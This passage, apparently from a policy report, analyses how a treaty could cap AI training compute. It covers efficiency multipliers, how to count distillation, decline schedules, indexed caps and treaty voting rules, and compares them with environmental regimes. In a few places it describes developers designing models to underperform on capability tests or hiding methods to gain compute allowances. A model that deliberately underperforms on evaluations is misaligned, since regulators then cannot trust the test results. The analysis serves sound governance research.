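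The list and the research restrictions would work better in some areas than others. In monitored runs, inspectors can read the code, so the list might hold g close to 1. Both measures would probably be weakest on data, because a developer could get a better model without using a new technique by applying approved filtering methods to better sources. Inspectors would then have to judge whether that broke the rules.

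Nobody checks the methods used below 10^22 FLOP, and Barnett's catalogue suggests that researchers can achieve a lot with that little compute. Researchers developed 24 of his 36 innovations with less than that in total. Of the 23 innovations with known hardware, 15 needed no more than sixteen H100s. Slowing progress in this range would depend almost entirely on the research restrictions, and Barnett argues that governments need to combine compute caps with other measures, such as legal limits on research.

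### Checking a ban on ideas

Inspectors can count chips and measure a building's power supply, but a new training method may exist only in a few people's heads. Scher and colleagues therefore propose that American and Chinese officials interview people who have worked on restricted topics, track where they are employed, and place auditors in organisations whose work is hard to distinguish from forbidden research. An unapproved method in a monitored training run would also be evidence that somebody had broken the ban.

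This is more practical if only a few researchers matter. The treaty's drafters estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, a few hundred of whom are critical to frontier development. A government that recruited many of those few hundred for a secret programme would find it hard to hide their disappearance. But around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher and colleagues admit that a handful of researchers with ordinary computers could work on a different approach to AI unnoticed.

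Barnett adds in *The Closing Window* that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. Governments that won't admit inspectors to military data centres may also refuse them access to classified research. Without that access, even a government with no secret programme would have trouble convincing its rivals that it has none. If AI systems can do the research, interviewing people and tracking their jobs will be far less effective.

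Nobody outside a secret programme would know what share of progress the ban was blocking. Whether that share is 50% or 90% changes the cap required after ten years by a factor of 10,000. Monitored runs would not reveal which figure was right, because they use only the old methods.

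## Counting effective compute instead of lowering the number

A treaty could leave its cap at 10^24 FLOP permanently and change how it counts a FLOP. Inspectors would multiply the training compute of each run, C, by an efficiency multiplier, m, and compare the result with the original cap, C0:

C × m ≤ C0

A developer whose methods need a third as much compute as base-date methods has an m of 3 and may use up to a third of C0. If all developers use the same methods, m equals E(t) for everyone and the largest lawful run is C0 / E(t), as under a falling cap. The two rules give different results only when some developers have better methods than others.

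### Two developers under one treaty

Suppose some years into a treaty with a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the leading developer needs an eighth of the original compute for a given result and a follower needs a quarter. If the parties lower the cap, they have to pick one number for both developers, whereas the multiplier rule gives the leader an m of 8 and the follower an m of 4.

| Rule | Leader may use | Follower may use | Leader's effective compute | Follower's effective compute |
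|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling cap, set by the leader's methods | 1.25 × 10^23 | 1.25 × 10^23 | 10^24 | 5 × 10^23 |
| Falling cap, set by the follower's methods | 2.5 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| Separate multipliers | 1.25 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 10^24 | 10^24 |

With a single cap, either the follower gets half the effective compute the parties intended or the leader gets twice as much. With separate multipliers, both developers have the same limit on effective compute but different limits on physical compute.

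Multipliers would also protect developers who keep to MIRI's list of permitted methods from a falling cap. Their m stays at 1, so they keep the full 10^24 FLOP. But a developer could switch methods after inspectors have set its multiplier. If the follower trains with the leader's methods and still uses 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, it gets twice the permitted effective compute. Inspectors would therefore have to confirm that the code running on the chips is the code they assessed.

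The rule would also give developers less reason to look for better training methods. Under a falling cap, a developer that doubles its efficiency can train a better model until the parties next lower the cap. Under an accurate multiplier, it can only train the same model for half the price, and at MIRI's estimate of about a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP, that saving is trivial for a large company. A developer would have more reason to hide better methods, because reporting an m of 4 when the true value is 8 would double the compute it could use.

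### Comparing a new recipe with a reference

The most direct way to set a multiplier is to train models with the developer's recipe and see how much compute the base-date recipe needs to match them. The treaty's technical body could train reference models with the base-date recipe once, at 10^21, 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. The series would take about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP and cost a little over a million dollars. Each developer would then train small pilot models with its own recipe, and the body would score them on the same tests as the reference models.

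Suppose a pilot trained on 10^22 FLOP scores as well as a reference model trained on 6 × 10^22. The multiplier is 6, so the developer may use about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP in the full run. But if a smaller pilot, at 10^21 FLOP, gave a multiplier of only 4, the recipe's advantage is growing with scale. If that trend continues, the multiplier will be almost 10 at the size of the full run, which would then use about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute. To stay within the cap, the developer should be allowed only 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The body can make this correction if the trend continues smoothly, but it cannot predict a gain that appears only in runs larger than the pilots.

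A reference run tests the entire recipe at once, including the data, so it doesn't matter whether the gains from separate techniques would multiply. But the result depends heavily on the choice of reference. When Ho and colleagues switched the reference family from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, their estimate of a year's progress rose from fourfold to twentyfold. Under an effective-compute cap of 10^24 FLOP, that change would reduce the largest lawful run after a year's progress from 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP to 5 × 10^22. Negotiators would have to agree on the reference family before anyone knew whom it favored.

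The developer has to hand over a working recipe and its data, or at least run them where inspectors can watch. It also has a reason to score badly on benchmarks, because a low score earns a larger compute allowance. Heim and Koessler warn that companies could choose convenient evaluations or design models to underperform on them while keeping the abilities the tests are meant to measure. They consider error on held-out text harder to manipulate, though a developer could still raise its error on the agreed text by training mostly on other material.

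Pilots also miss much of what happens after pre-training. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators build a roughly tenfold safety buffer into a compute threshold to allow for future post-training improvements. Applied to this cap, the buffer would cut the developer's 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP to 1.1 × 10^22, just above the level at which MIRI wants monitoring to begin.

### Pricing each technique

The technical body could instead publish a table with a coefficient for every known technique. A developer would declare which techniques it used and multiply their coefficients. This requires less disclosure than a reference run because the developer can name a technique without explaining how it made the technique work. Inspectors would still need to read some code to check the declaration.

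One proposal for international rules, published online, contains a small table of this kind for number formats. An operation on shorter, less precise numbers contributes somewhat less to the result, so the proposal counts in "standard FLOP", with these example coefficients:

| Number format | Standard FLOP per multiplication | Multiplications allowed by a cap of 10^24 standard FLOP |
|---|---|---|
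| 4-bit | 0.7 | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| 8-bit | 1.0 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 16-bit | 1.2 | 8.3 × 10^23 |
| 32-bit | 1.3 | 7.7 × 10^23 |
| 64-bit | 1.33 | 7.5 × 10^23 |

The coefficients are open to negotiation. Ideally they would come from experiments that repeat the same training run and change only the format. The highest coefficient is 1.9 times the lowest, a difference equal to about seven months of algorithmic progress at g = 3, so a mistake in setting them would do limited damage. When a discovery of another kind makes training more efficient, the proposal would have a board of experts vote to lower the thresholds rather than assign a coefficient.

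A table suits number formats because there are only a few of them and they are easy to identify in code. Most other improvements interact. Heim and Koessler give the example of a number of layers that works well with one learning rate but not with another. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, and in others by Patel and Han, multiplying the separate savings overstated the combined saving almost threefold. A table that multiplied savings this way would allow a developer only about a third of the intended effective compute. The body could add corrections for pairs of techniques, but the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue form 630 pairs, and some effects may involve three or more techniques.

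Each entry in the table would also need to be a formula that depends on the size of the run, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute. On Gundlach and colleagues' figures, a single coefficient taken from an easily reached error level in their small experiments would undercount the effective compute of a 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP run by a factor of about 45.

Loopholes are the other weakness. A new technique adds nothing to a developer's effective compute count until the body lists it, so developers benefit from keeping techniques secret for as long as possible. They could also alter a listed technique just enough to dispute whether the entry still covers it. Better data would be nearly impossible to list. As Heim and Koessler point out, there is no objective or standardised measure of data quality, and better data may account for most of the recent progress.

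### One index for everyone

Under the simplest method, the technical body estimates E once a year and applies it to every run, much as governments adjust pensions for inflation. If E is 10, a run of 10^23 FLOP counts as 10^24. This has the same effect as dividing the cap by E, so it has the same difficulty with the leader and the follower as a falling cap. It may still be useful politically, because the number in the treaty stays the same and the parties argue about a measurement instead of a concession.

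An index requires developers to disclose the fewest secrets, because none of them has to justify its own multiplier. The body can calculate the index from released models, the compute that states report, and pooled results that don't identify companies. Because the index measures the total gain, the body doesn't have to assume that separate gains multiply. But if gains depend on scale, the same index will favor some training recipes over others, depending on the size of run they suit.

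A company would find it harder to game an index than its own multiplier, since a single low result may hardly change the estimate. But all developers benefit from a low index, and the few with the best methods could delay releasing their strongest models until the body had finished measuring. An index based on the average would also leave developers with better-than-average methods with more effective compute than the parties intended. For a freeze, the index should therefore track the most efficient methods known, even though developers with less efficient methods would lose part of their allowance.

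### Charging a run for its ancestors

None of these methods deals well with distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a large one. Inspectors can treat the result as a gain in efficiency or count the large model's training compute toward the small model's total.

The standard-FLOP proposal takes the second approach. It counts all the computation in a run's causal history, back to before September 2021. That includes the training of any base model the developer starts from and of any model that may have produced some of the training data. The count is recursive, so if the base model learned from an older model, the older model's training counts too. A developer can avoid this bookkeeping by starting from random weights and using only data that provably existed before September 2021.

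A developer might train a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, using 100 billion tokens generated by a larger model that took 10^25 FLOP to train. If the larger model has 100 billion parameters, generating the tokens takes about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, at the usual two operations per parameter per token.

| What the rule counts | Charge for the new model |
|---|---|
| The final training run | 5 × 10^23 |
| The final run and the writing of the data | 5.2 × 10^23 |
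| The entire causal history | 1.05 × 10^25 |

The middle row is close to the wording of the European Union's AI Act. Heim and Koessler quote a recital to the Act that counts cumulative computation across activities such as pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. The recital does not mention the compute used to train the model that wrote the data, which makes up nearly all of the last figure. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the new model is lawful by the first two counts but ten times over the limit by the third.

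California considered a different rule for base models in a 2024 bill, which the legislature passed but the governor vetoed. The bill, described in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Models made by fine-tuning a covered model would have had their own threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million, so a developer could have fine-tuned a covered model below that threshold without creating a new covered model. Under a causal-history cap, anyone fine-tuning a model already above the cap would break the rules with the first operation. MIRI's agreement lets developers post-train such models with up to 10^23 FLOP, so it would need an exception to adopt the causal-history rule.

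Counting compute by causal history avoids having to estimate how much a model learned from its teacher, but for the same reason it can be unreasonably strict. A teacher that generated one page of the training data adds as much to the total as one that generated all of it. Chatbot text is now all over the web, so a developer using a recent crawl might have to add up the training compute of every model whose output it contains. In practice, most lawful developers would have to use old data and miss much of the recent improvement in data quality. Anthony Aguirre's version in *Keep the Future Human* is milder because it adds only a share of the other model's training compute, but somebody has to decide how large that share is.

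Heim and Koessler object to counting fine-tuning partly because other developers fine-tune the same base model many times, and the compute would have to be recounted each time. Under a causal-history rule, each recount only requires adding the fine-tuning compute to the base model's recorded total, provided that record is trustworthy. Old models often have no such record, and a developer who gets training data by questioning a rival's chatbot will not keep one.

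### What companies did with the measure

AI companies have used effective compute to decide when to test their models. Anthropic (2023) adopted it in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary commitment to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute it would have taken to train a model without improvements in pre-training or fine-tuning, and estimated it from measures such as error on a test set.

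The company promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run. A fourfold increase in raw compute corresponds to doubling both the model's size and its training data. The company would also test every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and software tools. The tests were supposed to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If a model was just below that warning level, its effective compute could increase fourfold before the next test and still be a third below the dangerous level. OpenAI planned to test at every twofold increase, and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase.

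Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its log of policy changes that it had not designed its tests in one area to show a sixfold buffer, because its techniques could not predict one with confidence. In an October 2024 revision, the company dropped the sixfold figure, kept the fourfold step and lengthened the interval to six months. A critic complained in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that the company now promised only to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due.

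Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defined a K-fold increase in effective compute as an improvement on relevant tasks equal to that from training the baseline model with K times the compute. The company planned to track this with a weighted mix of datasets in fields such as coding and science, but called the method an open research question. It had no metric for improvements after pre-training, so it counted those in calendar time.

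The same version came close to capping effective compute. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic could yet provide, the company would not train another with at least as much effective compute, and would pause any run that reached that level. A treaty could copy this by stopping each run when its score matched that of a reference model at the cap. This rule would limit capability directly, and would depend on the tests as much as any other capability limit does.

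Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, no longer contains the fourfold trigger. The company instead publishes a risk report every three to six months, and an extra analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. A footnote still combines compute and efficiency, counting a threefold increase in each as a ninefold "effective scaleup". Anthropic rewrote nearly the whole policy in 2026, so the trigger's removal doesn't show that it rejected effective compute in particular. Still, even with full access to its own models, the company now uses its judgment and a regular schedule to decide when to analyse them. An error in the multiplier would also matter more in a treaty, because it would permit a dangerous model or ban a harmless one, whereas under Anthropic's earlier policy it meant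 testing a model at the wrong time.

### Doubts about a legal unit

Heim and Koessler call effective compute highly promising but recommend that regulators not use it yet. They rate it above raw compute as an indicator of risk and think it would need updating less often. They rate it lower on ease of measurement, resistance to gaming and ease of verification by outsiders.

Heim and Koessler see no agreement on what kind of performance to measure or when to measure it. Prediction error falls smoothly as compute increases but is a poor guide to harm. Benchmarks are closer to real abilities, but scores can jump suddenly and depend on how evaluators prompt the model. A developer also cannot know the effective compute of a planned run until it has trained the model, and they consider forecasts highly unreliable. A cap on effective compute therefore loses one of the main advantages of an ordinary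 compute cap, which is that inspectors can apply it before training. Pilot runs restore part of that advantage if they predict the full run well.

Because effective compute combines compute with performance, officials might also mistake it for a full measure of risk and neglect other assessments. Heim and Koessler think that with standard methods it could one day do for AI what GDP per capita does for economies. For now, they recommend it for use inside companies, which have the tools and access to measure it.

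### The secrets a multiplier needs

The main objection to individual multipliers is that inspectors must learn developers' most closely guarded secrets. Inspectors can check raw compute from chip records, but to do a reference run they need the training recipe and the data. Rivals could also learn from the multiplier. If a rival finds out that a developer may use 1.25 × 10^23 FLOP under a cap of 10^24, it knows that the developer's methods are eight times as efficient as those of the base date. Heim and Koessler warn that publishing effective compute alongside raw compute could intensify competition in this way.

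Under the strictest drafts, inspectors would already learn most of this. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets them see the code and data of monitored runs, so a multiplier would reveal little more. The AI Futures Project's Plan A goes further and has companies publish their methods, which leaves few secrets to protect. These arguments only hold if the treaty's parties have accepted that much openness, and rival states may refuse it.

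Confidential review is less demanding. Anthropic now plans to show outside reviewers versions of its risk reports with few or no redactions. The reviewers publish their conclusions but are not allowed to disclose details such as a model's architecture, cost or size, and the company can divide the sections among several reviewers so that none sees everything. Treaty inspectors could review multipliers the same way and publish only whether each run complied. But Anthropic selects its own reviewers and describes the practice as an experiment, and an inspector from a competing country would be harder to trust with a training recipe.

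Inspectors could also let the developer run its recipe on a sealed machine that releases only test scores. They would learn how efficient the recipe is without learning how it works, though they would still need assurance that the developer uses the same recipe in the full run.

Finally, the treaty could make disclosure optional and assign a high multiplier to anyone who declines. Suppose the best methods known to the technical body have an m of 8, and it assigns secretive developers an m of 16. They may use 6.25 × 10^22 FLOP, while a lagging developer that proves its m is 4 may use four times as much. Most developers would have good reason to disclose. But a developer whose secret methods have an m of 20 would rather accept the default, and would get 1.25 times the intended effective compute. The default therefore has to be higher than the best efficiency anyone could be hiding, which is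 the quantity the body knows least about.

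## Fixed schedules of decline

Parties that distrust multipliers can agree on every future cut when they sign. A decline schedule lists dates and values for the cap, such as 10^24 FLOP in the first year, 10^23 in the second and 10^22 in the third. Officials only need to know the date to apply it, but negotiators have to guess g, the yearly rate of algorithmic progress, years in advance.

### Choices in writing a schedule

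The cap can drop in steps or fall continuously. With steps, better algorithms keep loosening the cap between one drop and the next. At g = 10, the effective compute of the largest lawful run grows tenfold during a year-long step and 1.8-fold during a three-month step. Developers also have a reason to start their biggest runs just before each drop. A continuous formula removes the rush:

C(t) = C0 / h^t

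where h is the factor by which the parties cut the cap each year. The formula divides by a fixed factor because subtracting a fixed amount would soon leave nothing. A cap that lost two thirds of its starting value every year would reach zero after eighteen months.

The cuts don't have to be equal. The parties could lower the cap from 10^24 to 10^21 FLOP in three years by cutting it tenfold each year, or by cutting it a hundredfold in the first year and about threefold in each of the next two. At g = 10, the early cut limits the largest permitted training run to a tenth of the intended effective compute after one year, and the parties can relax the cap if such a large cut proves unnecessary. If they leave the hundredfold cut until last, developers can use ten times the intended effective compute after two years, and models trained then will still exist after the cut.

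Unlike a schedule for phasing out a harmful chemical, a compute schedule can't end at zero, because that would ban all training. It needs a lowest value, perhaps the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI wants monitoring to begin. Tenfold yearly cuts would lower the cap from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in two years. After that, the cap would stay fixed while more efficient algorithms allowed developers to train more capable models under it, so a lowest value only postpones the problem unless algorithmic progress has stopped by then.

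Some training runs will be under way when the cap drops. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, included a rule for the same problem with half-built factories. The original text (*Article 2*, United Nations Environment Programme) let a developed country add a new plant's output to its 1986 baseline if the plant was under construction or contract before 16 September 1987 and finished by the end of 1990, among other conditions. A compute treaty could likewise apply the cap in force on the day a run starts and set a deadline for finishing. This is safe if the developer must also commit to its methods that day. If it can switch to better methods during the run, a six-month run at g = 10 could have up to 3.2 times the intended effective compute.

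If the schedule matches algorithmic progress, banning models trained under an earlier, higher cap would achieve little, because a model trained with 10^24 FLOP at the start is no more capable than one trained with 10^21 FLOP three years later. But the 10^23 FLOP that Scher and colleagues allow for post-training old models would have to fall too. If this allowance stayed the same while the main cap fell tenfold a year, after three years it would be a hundred times the cap for a new model. If the cap falls faster than algorithms improve, old models become better than anything a newcomer may train, which gives their owners an advantage that nobody can lawfully challenge.

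### Limits that fell on a timetable

Several environmental limits have fallen by dates and amounts that governments fixed in advance. If a limit falls from a to b in n years, the average yearly cut is

1 − (b/a)^(1/n).

The Montreal Protocol first limited CFCs, then widely used in refrigeration and aerosols, to 80% of their 1986 level from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. The parties later tightened this schedule. Under UNEP's *Article 2A*, the limit for developed countries fell from 100% in 1993 to 25% in 1994 and zero in 1996, apart from essential uses and some production for developing countries. Less harmful substitutes called HCFCs had a slower timetable. According to UNEP's *Annex C*, developed countries froze consumption in 1996 and had to cut it by 90% by 2015 and end it by 2020, except for 0.5% allowed until 2030 for a few listed uses.

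HFCs replaced many of these chemicals. They spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 the parties added the Kigali Amendment. Under UNEP's *Article 2J*, most developed countries may use up to 90% of their baseline from 2019, 60% from 2024, 30% from 2029, 20% from 2034 and 15% from 2036. Developing countries have later dates, given in UNEP's *Annex F*. The group that includes China froze its use in 2024 and must cut it to 20% of its baseline by 2045, while India, Pakistan and several Middle Eastern countries must freeze theirs in 2028 and cut it to 15% by 2047.

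The European Union's Emissions Trading System (ETS) caps emissions from power stations, factories, ships and aircraft. Each year the EU lowers the cap by a "linear reduction factor", a percentage of average allowances in 2008–2012. The International Carbon Action Partnership's factsheet *EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)* gives factors of 1.74% for 2013–2020, 2.2% for 2021–2023, 4.3% for 2024–2027 and 4.4% from 2028. The current factor lowers the cap by 84 million tonnes a year, according to the web page *Increasing Climate Protection Ambition* by DEHSt, Germany's emissions trading authority. That is about 7% of the 2026 cap of 1,185 million tonnes.

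| Limit | Fall | Average yearly cut |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs, original timetable | 80% to 50% of baseline, 1993–1998 | 9% |
| CFCs, as tightened | 100% to 25%, 1993–1994, then zero in 1996 | 75% in the first year |
| HCFCs, developed countries | 100% to 10%, 1996–2015 | 11% |
| HFCs, most developed countries | 90% to 15%, 2019–2036 | 10% |
| HFCs, China's group | 100% to 20%, 2024–2045 | 7% |
| HFCs, India's group | 100% to 15%, 2028–2047 | 10% |
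| EU ETS, fixed installations | 2,084 to 1,816 million tonnes, 2013–2020 | 2% |
| EU ETS, current factor | 84 million tonnes off 1,185 million | 7% |
| Compute cap, g = 3 | 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP in one year | 67% |
| Compute cap, g = 10 | 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP in one year | 90% |

Most of these limits fell by about a tenth a year or less. The HFC limit for developed countries takes seventeen years to fall sixfold. A compute cap would have to fall that far in about twenty months at g = 3, or nine months at g = 10. Only the tightened CFC timetable included a cut as deep as g = 3 requires. Governments had to make that cut only once, on the way to zero, whereas they would have to cut a compute cap by that much every year.

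### Why those limits could keep falling

The environmental timetables phase out a harmful substance while industry switches to substitutes. IGSD (2016), an institute that works on climate policy, expected early cuts in rich countries to make alternatives to HFCs cheap and plentiful by the time developing countries needed them. Rich countries also agreed to help pay for the change. Later cuts can then cost less than earlier ones, and the phase-out is complete once the last users have switched. The substitutes sometimes cause their own problems, as HFCs did, but the parties can deal with those separately.

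Even if a falling compute cap works perfectly, it only keeps the best lawful model in the tenth year as good as the best in the first, and the parties still have to cut again in the eleventh. When HFCs become scarce, companies look for other coolants, as the parties to that agreement hoped, but the nearest thing to a substitute for compute is a better algorithm, which undermines the cap. A published schedule lets developers know years ahead how much efficiency they will have to find.

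A tonne of a given HFC does about the same damage whether it escapes in 2019 or 2036, so the Kigali percentages roughly determine how much harm the parties allow. But nobody can tell how much harm a cap of 10^22 FLOP would allow in the third year of a compute treaty until they know what algorithms can do by then.

### The argument for deciding in advance

Governments reopened both the CFC timetable and the European one, although the apparent appeal of a schedule is that states that find it hard to agree need to bargain only once. The EU tightened its factor twice and is now considering loosening it. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (July 2026) proposed lowering the factor to 3.7% for 2031–2035 and 1.7% for 2036–2040. Keeping the current factor would take the cap to zero around 2040, which the Commission called unrealistic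 and stricter than EU climate law requires.

There were also more immediate pressures. The European Commission's proposal notes that the Council asked for the review in March, partly because of volatile carbon prices and their effect on electricity bills. CNA's *EU reforms carbon market under pressure from industry* reports that Italy, Poland and the Czech Republic wanted a weaker system, while Spain and the Scandinavian countries defended it. Carbon analyst Mark Lewis estimates in OPIS's *EU ETS Proposal Softens Carbon Cap Cuts* that the changes would let covered installations emit for nearly a decade longer than expected.

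A compute schedule would probably come under pressure sooner. Negotiators would sign it while central estimates of g ranged from about 3 to 20. They could not count on the treaty to slow progress enough to make this uncertainty unimportant, since Barnett found that caps alone probably would not slow it dramatically. Once better estimates arrived, the parties disadvantaged by the original estimate would want to renegotiate.

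A fixed schedule lets developers plan ahead. This matters less for a training run that lasts months than for a steelworks that will run for decades, but it helps a company decide how many chips to buy. However, developers care about how good their next model can be, and a limit in FLOP leaves that uncertain. If the cap falls tenfold a year and algorithms improve only threefold, a company will know exactly how much compute it can use in three years, but the model it plans to train then may be worse than its current one.

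The parties also don't have to trust an expert body to set the cap each year. This helps when they are rivals, because there is no such body to bribe or intimidate. They still need inspectors to check the runs, and they still depend on experts, whose estimates are written into the treaty at the start, when they know least about what will happen during its term.

The best argument for a schedule is that the cuts go ahead if later talks fail. The Montreal Protocol's original 50% cut in CFCs applied unless two thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. The EU's 4.4% factor has no end date in the text reproduced by Better Regulation, a legal information service. Governments that want weaker cuts have to win a change in the law.

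Deadlock keeps the scheduled cuts in place, whether or not they are large enough. Suppose the treaty cuts the cap threefold a year, but algorithmic efficiency turns out to grow tenfold a year (g = 10). After three years, the cap would be about 37 times too high. Deeper cuts would need the parties' agreement, and any state content with the loose cap could refuse, so the schedule should err towards cutting too fast.

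### Tying the cap to a published index

The European carbon market began with too many allowances. By the end of 2012, companies had saved 1.75 billion of them, equal to about ten months of the 2013 cap. In 2015, the EU adopted an automatic rule to deal with surpluses, the Market Stability Reserve, which started in 2019.

Each year the European Commission publishes the number of unused allowances, and a fixed rule adjusts later auctions without any official having to decide whether the market needs it. If the total is above 1,096 million, the Commission withholds 24% of it from later auctions. If the total is between 833 and 1,096 million, the Commission withholds the part above 833 million. If it is below 400 million, the Commission releases 100 million from the reserve. The Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026) put the total at about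 1,023 million, so it will withhold about 190 million over the following year.

A compute treaty could include a similar formula. Let I(m) be a published index of algorithmic efficiency at time m, the date of the latest measurement, with a value of 1 at the start of the treaty. The cap at time t is

C(t) = C0 / (I(m) × h^(t − m)).

The formula uses the index for measured progress and the treaty's assumed annual growth factor, h, only for the time since the last measurement. Suppose that two years into the treaty, the latest index is six months old and stands at 20. With h = 10, a starting cap of 10^24 FLOP falls to 1.6 × 10^22. A fixed schedule of threefold annual cuts would lower it only to 1.1 × 10^23. If progress continued at the same rate after the measurement, true efficiency is now about 54. The fixed schedule then permits six times the intended effective compute, while the formula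 is slightly too strict.

The index has to be kept up to date. The European figure describes the end of 2025 but applies to auctions until August 2027, when it will be twenty months old. At g = 10, algorithms improve about 46-fold in twenty months. If h were 3, the largest legal run would by then have 7.4 times the intended effective compute. If the index were never more than six months old, the largest legal run would always have less than twice the intended amount.

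An efficiency index would also be much harder to calculate than a surplus of allowances, which the Commission gets by subtracting verified emissions from recorded supply. The result depends heavily on the method, so the treaty would have to specify the method, the tests and the reference models, and somebody would have to replace outdated tests. The index could be based on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, but they did not have enough models across a wide range of compute to check whether efficiency gains depend on the amount of compute used. The index might therefore exaggerate the savings available in small runs.

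A fixed schedule can serve as a fallback for a formula that ties the cap to measured algorithmic progress. The treaty could set the cap at the scheduled value or the formula's result, whichever is lower. If progress is faster than expected, the formula lowers the cap without a new negotiation. If experts cannot agree on how to measure that progress, the scheduled cuts continue. But if the schedule is too strict, the cap stays too low until the parties agree to relax it.

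Governments might want to limit how much the index can change the cap in one year. The EU has done this with the benchmarks that determine how many free emissions allowances a factory receives. It set the benchmarks using the most efficient 10% of installations in each sector, and lowers them as technology improves, at an annual rate that has both a minimum and a maximum. For 2021–2025 the maximum was 1.6% a year, and 31 of the 54 benchmarks fell by the full amount. In a compute treaty, a limit on annual cuts would take effect when algorithms were improving fastest, so the parties would at least need to carry the rest of the cut into the next year.

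Automatic rules don't end the bargaining either. When new heat and fuel benchmarks reduced free allowances in the EU carbon market for 2026–2030, industry and several governments objected. Negotiators then provisionally agreed on a cushion of about 121 million allowances, according to The Brussels Times' *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances*. The market's reserve cancels the allowances it holds above 400 million, but in November 2026 the European Parliament voted to raise that threshold to 700 million, according to Adnkronos' *Ets, l'Europarlamento cambia le regole del mercato della CO₂*. The Commission had wanted to end the cancellations altogether. The EU can make such changes by ordinary lawmaking, whereas a treaty that gave each rival a veto would make a formula harder to weaken and harder to repair.

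## Letting a technical body adjust the cap

Negotiators who don't trust their own forecasts can leave future cuts to people who will know more. Pistillo and colleagues recommend pairing any compute threshold with a mechanism for updating it, and several draft treaties include one. These mechanisms differ in who measures algorithmic progress, who decides on a new cap, how many of them have to agree, and what cap applies if they don't (the reversion point). The reversion point gets little attention but matters a great deal, because algorithms keep improving while the parties argue, and an unchanged cap then allows more capable models.

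### Procedures in the draft treaties

Miotti's 2023 treaty has the simplest procedure. The states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap. The treaty assigns nobody to measure progress and sets no voting rule. Under the general law of treaties, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, so any state could probably keep the old cap. The parties also promise to negotiate the creation of an international agency to take over the adjustments. The agency could lift the ban altogether if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

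Scher and colleagues divide the work between two bodies. The Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General, measures progress and proposes changes. The Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, appoints the Director-General and oversees the technical body. The council acts by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can change the cap immediately. That change expires after thirty days unless the council approves it, so either government can end it.

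The technical body bases its proposals partly on its own tests. To learn what a given amount of compute can now achieve, it may examine any model that a developer trains under the treaty's reporting rules. It also watches for new prompting methods that make old models more capable. All parties meet every three years to review the whole agreement, an interval that Scher and colleagues suspect may be too long for AI.

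The rule for non-urgent changes is less clear. Under one article the technical body proposes them, and under another it makes them itself, subject to a veto. If the second article applies, a routine cut stands unless a government objects, while an urgent cut lapses unless both governments approve it. A government could then stop an urgent cut by doing nothing but would have to oppose a routine one openly. A real treaty would need to settle this, since stalling is politically easier than a veto.

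A related version of the draft has no national veto. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, keeps the Director-General's thirty-day power but has a council of fifteen. Five seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten to elected states. The council tries to reach consensus for 24 hours, after which a simple majority of the members present and voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six states could keep a cut in force even if both the United States and China opposed it.

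The same six could also approve a higher cap if the Director-General proposed one. An exception for a single project, such as a medical model, needs the votes of two thirds of the council. Raising the cap for everyone would therefore be easier than exempting one developer, which is presumably an oversight.

Changing the voting rules themselves is harder under both drafts. In the two-power version, the council must agree by consensus, and other states can only make recommendations. In the fifteen-member version, a third of the parties must agree to consider an amendment, and then every party must accept it. If the council recommends the amendment, it passes unless a party rejects it within ninety days.

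In the proposal that counts in standard FLOP, the cap instead rises slightly every day by default, to avoid a sudden leap in capabilities when a pause ends. A board of experts can quickly vote to lower the cap after a discovery, and governments can't veto that decision. But a training run above the cap needs both a supermajority of the board and the unanimous consent of the governments.

The proposal doesn't specify the daily rise. At 0.1% a day, the cap would grow by 44% a year. At g = 3, the effective compute of the largest lawful run would then grow about 4.3-fold in each year that the board did not vote. The board would also have to decide what counts as a discovery, since many small improvements could add up to a large gain without any of them seeming worth a vote.

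### Why the old cap rewards delay

If the parties cannot agree on a cut under Miotti's treaty or either version of MIRI's draft, the old cap stays in force. Scher and colleagues see the consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits, and it prevents any one government from raising the cap alone. But a government that wants more capable models can get them by blocking cuts while algorithms improve.

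The reversion point affects the outcome even when both governments want some cut. Suppose a cap of 10^24 FLOP was right until a discovery made training ten times as efficient. State A wants a cap of 10^23, which would restore the original limit on effective compute. State B wants 4 × 10^23. Each state prefers caps closer to its own choice, measured by ratio, and each can veto a change.

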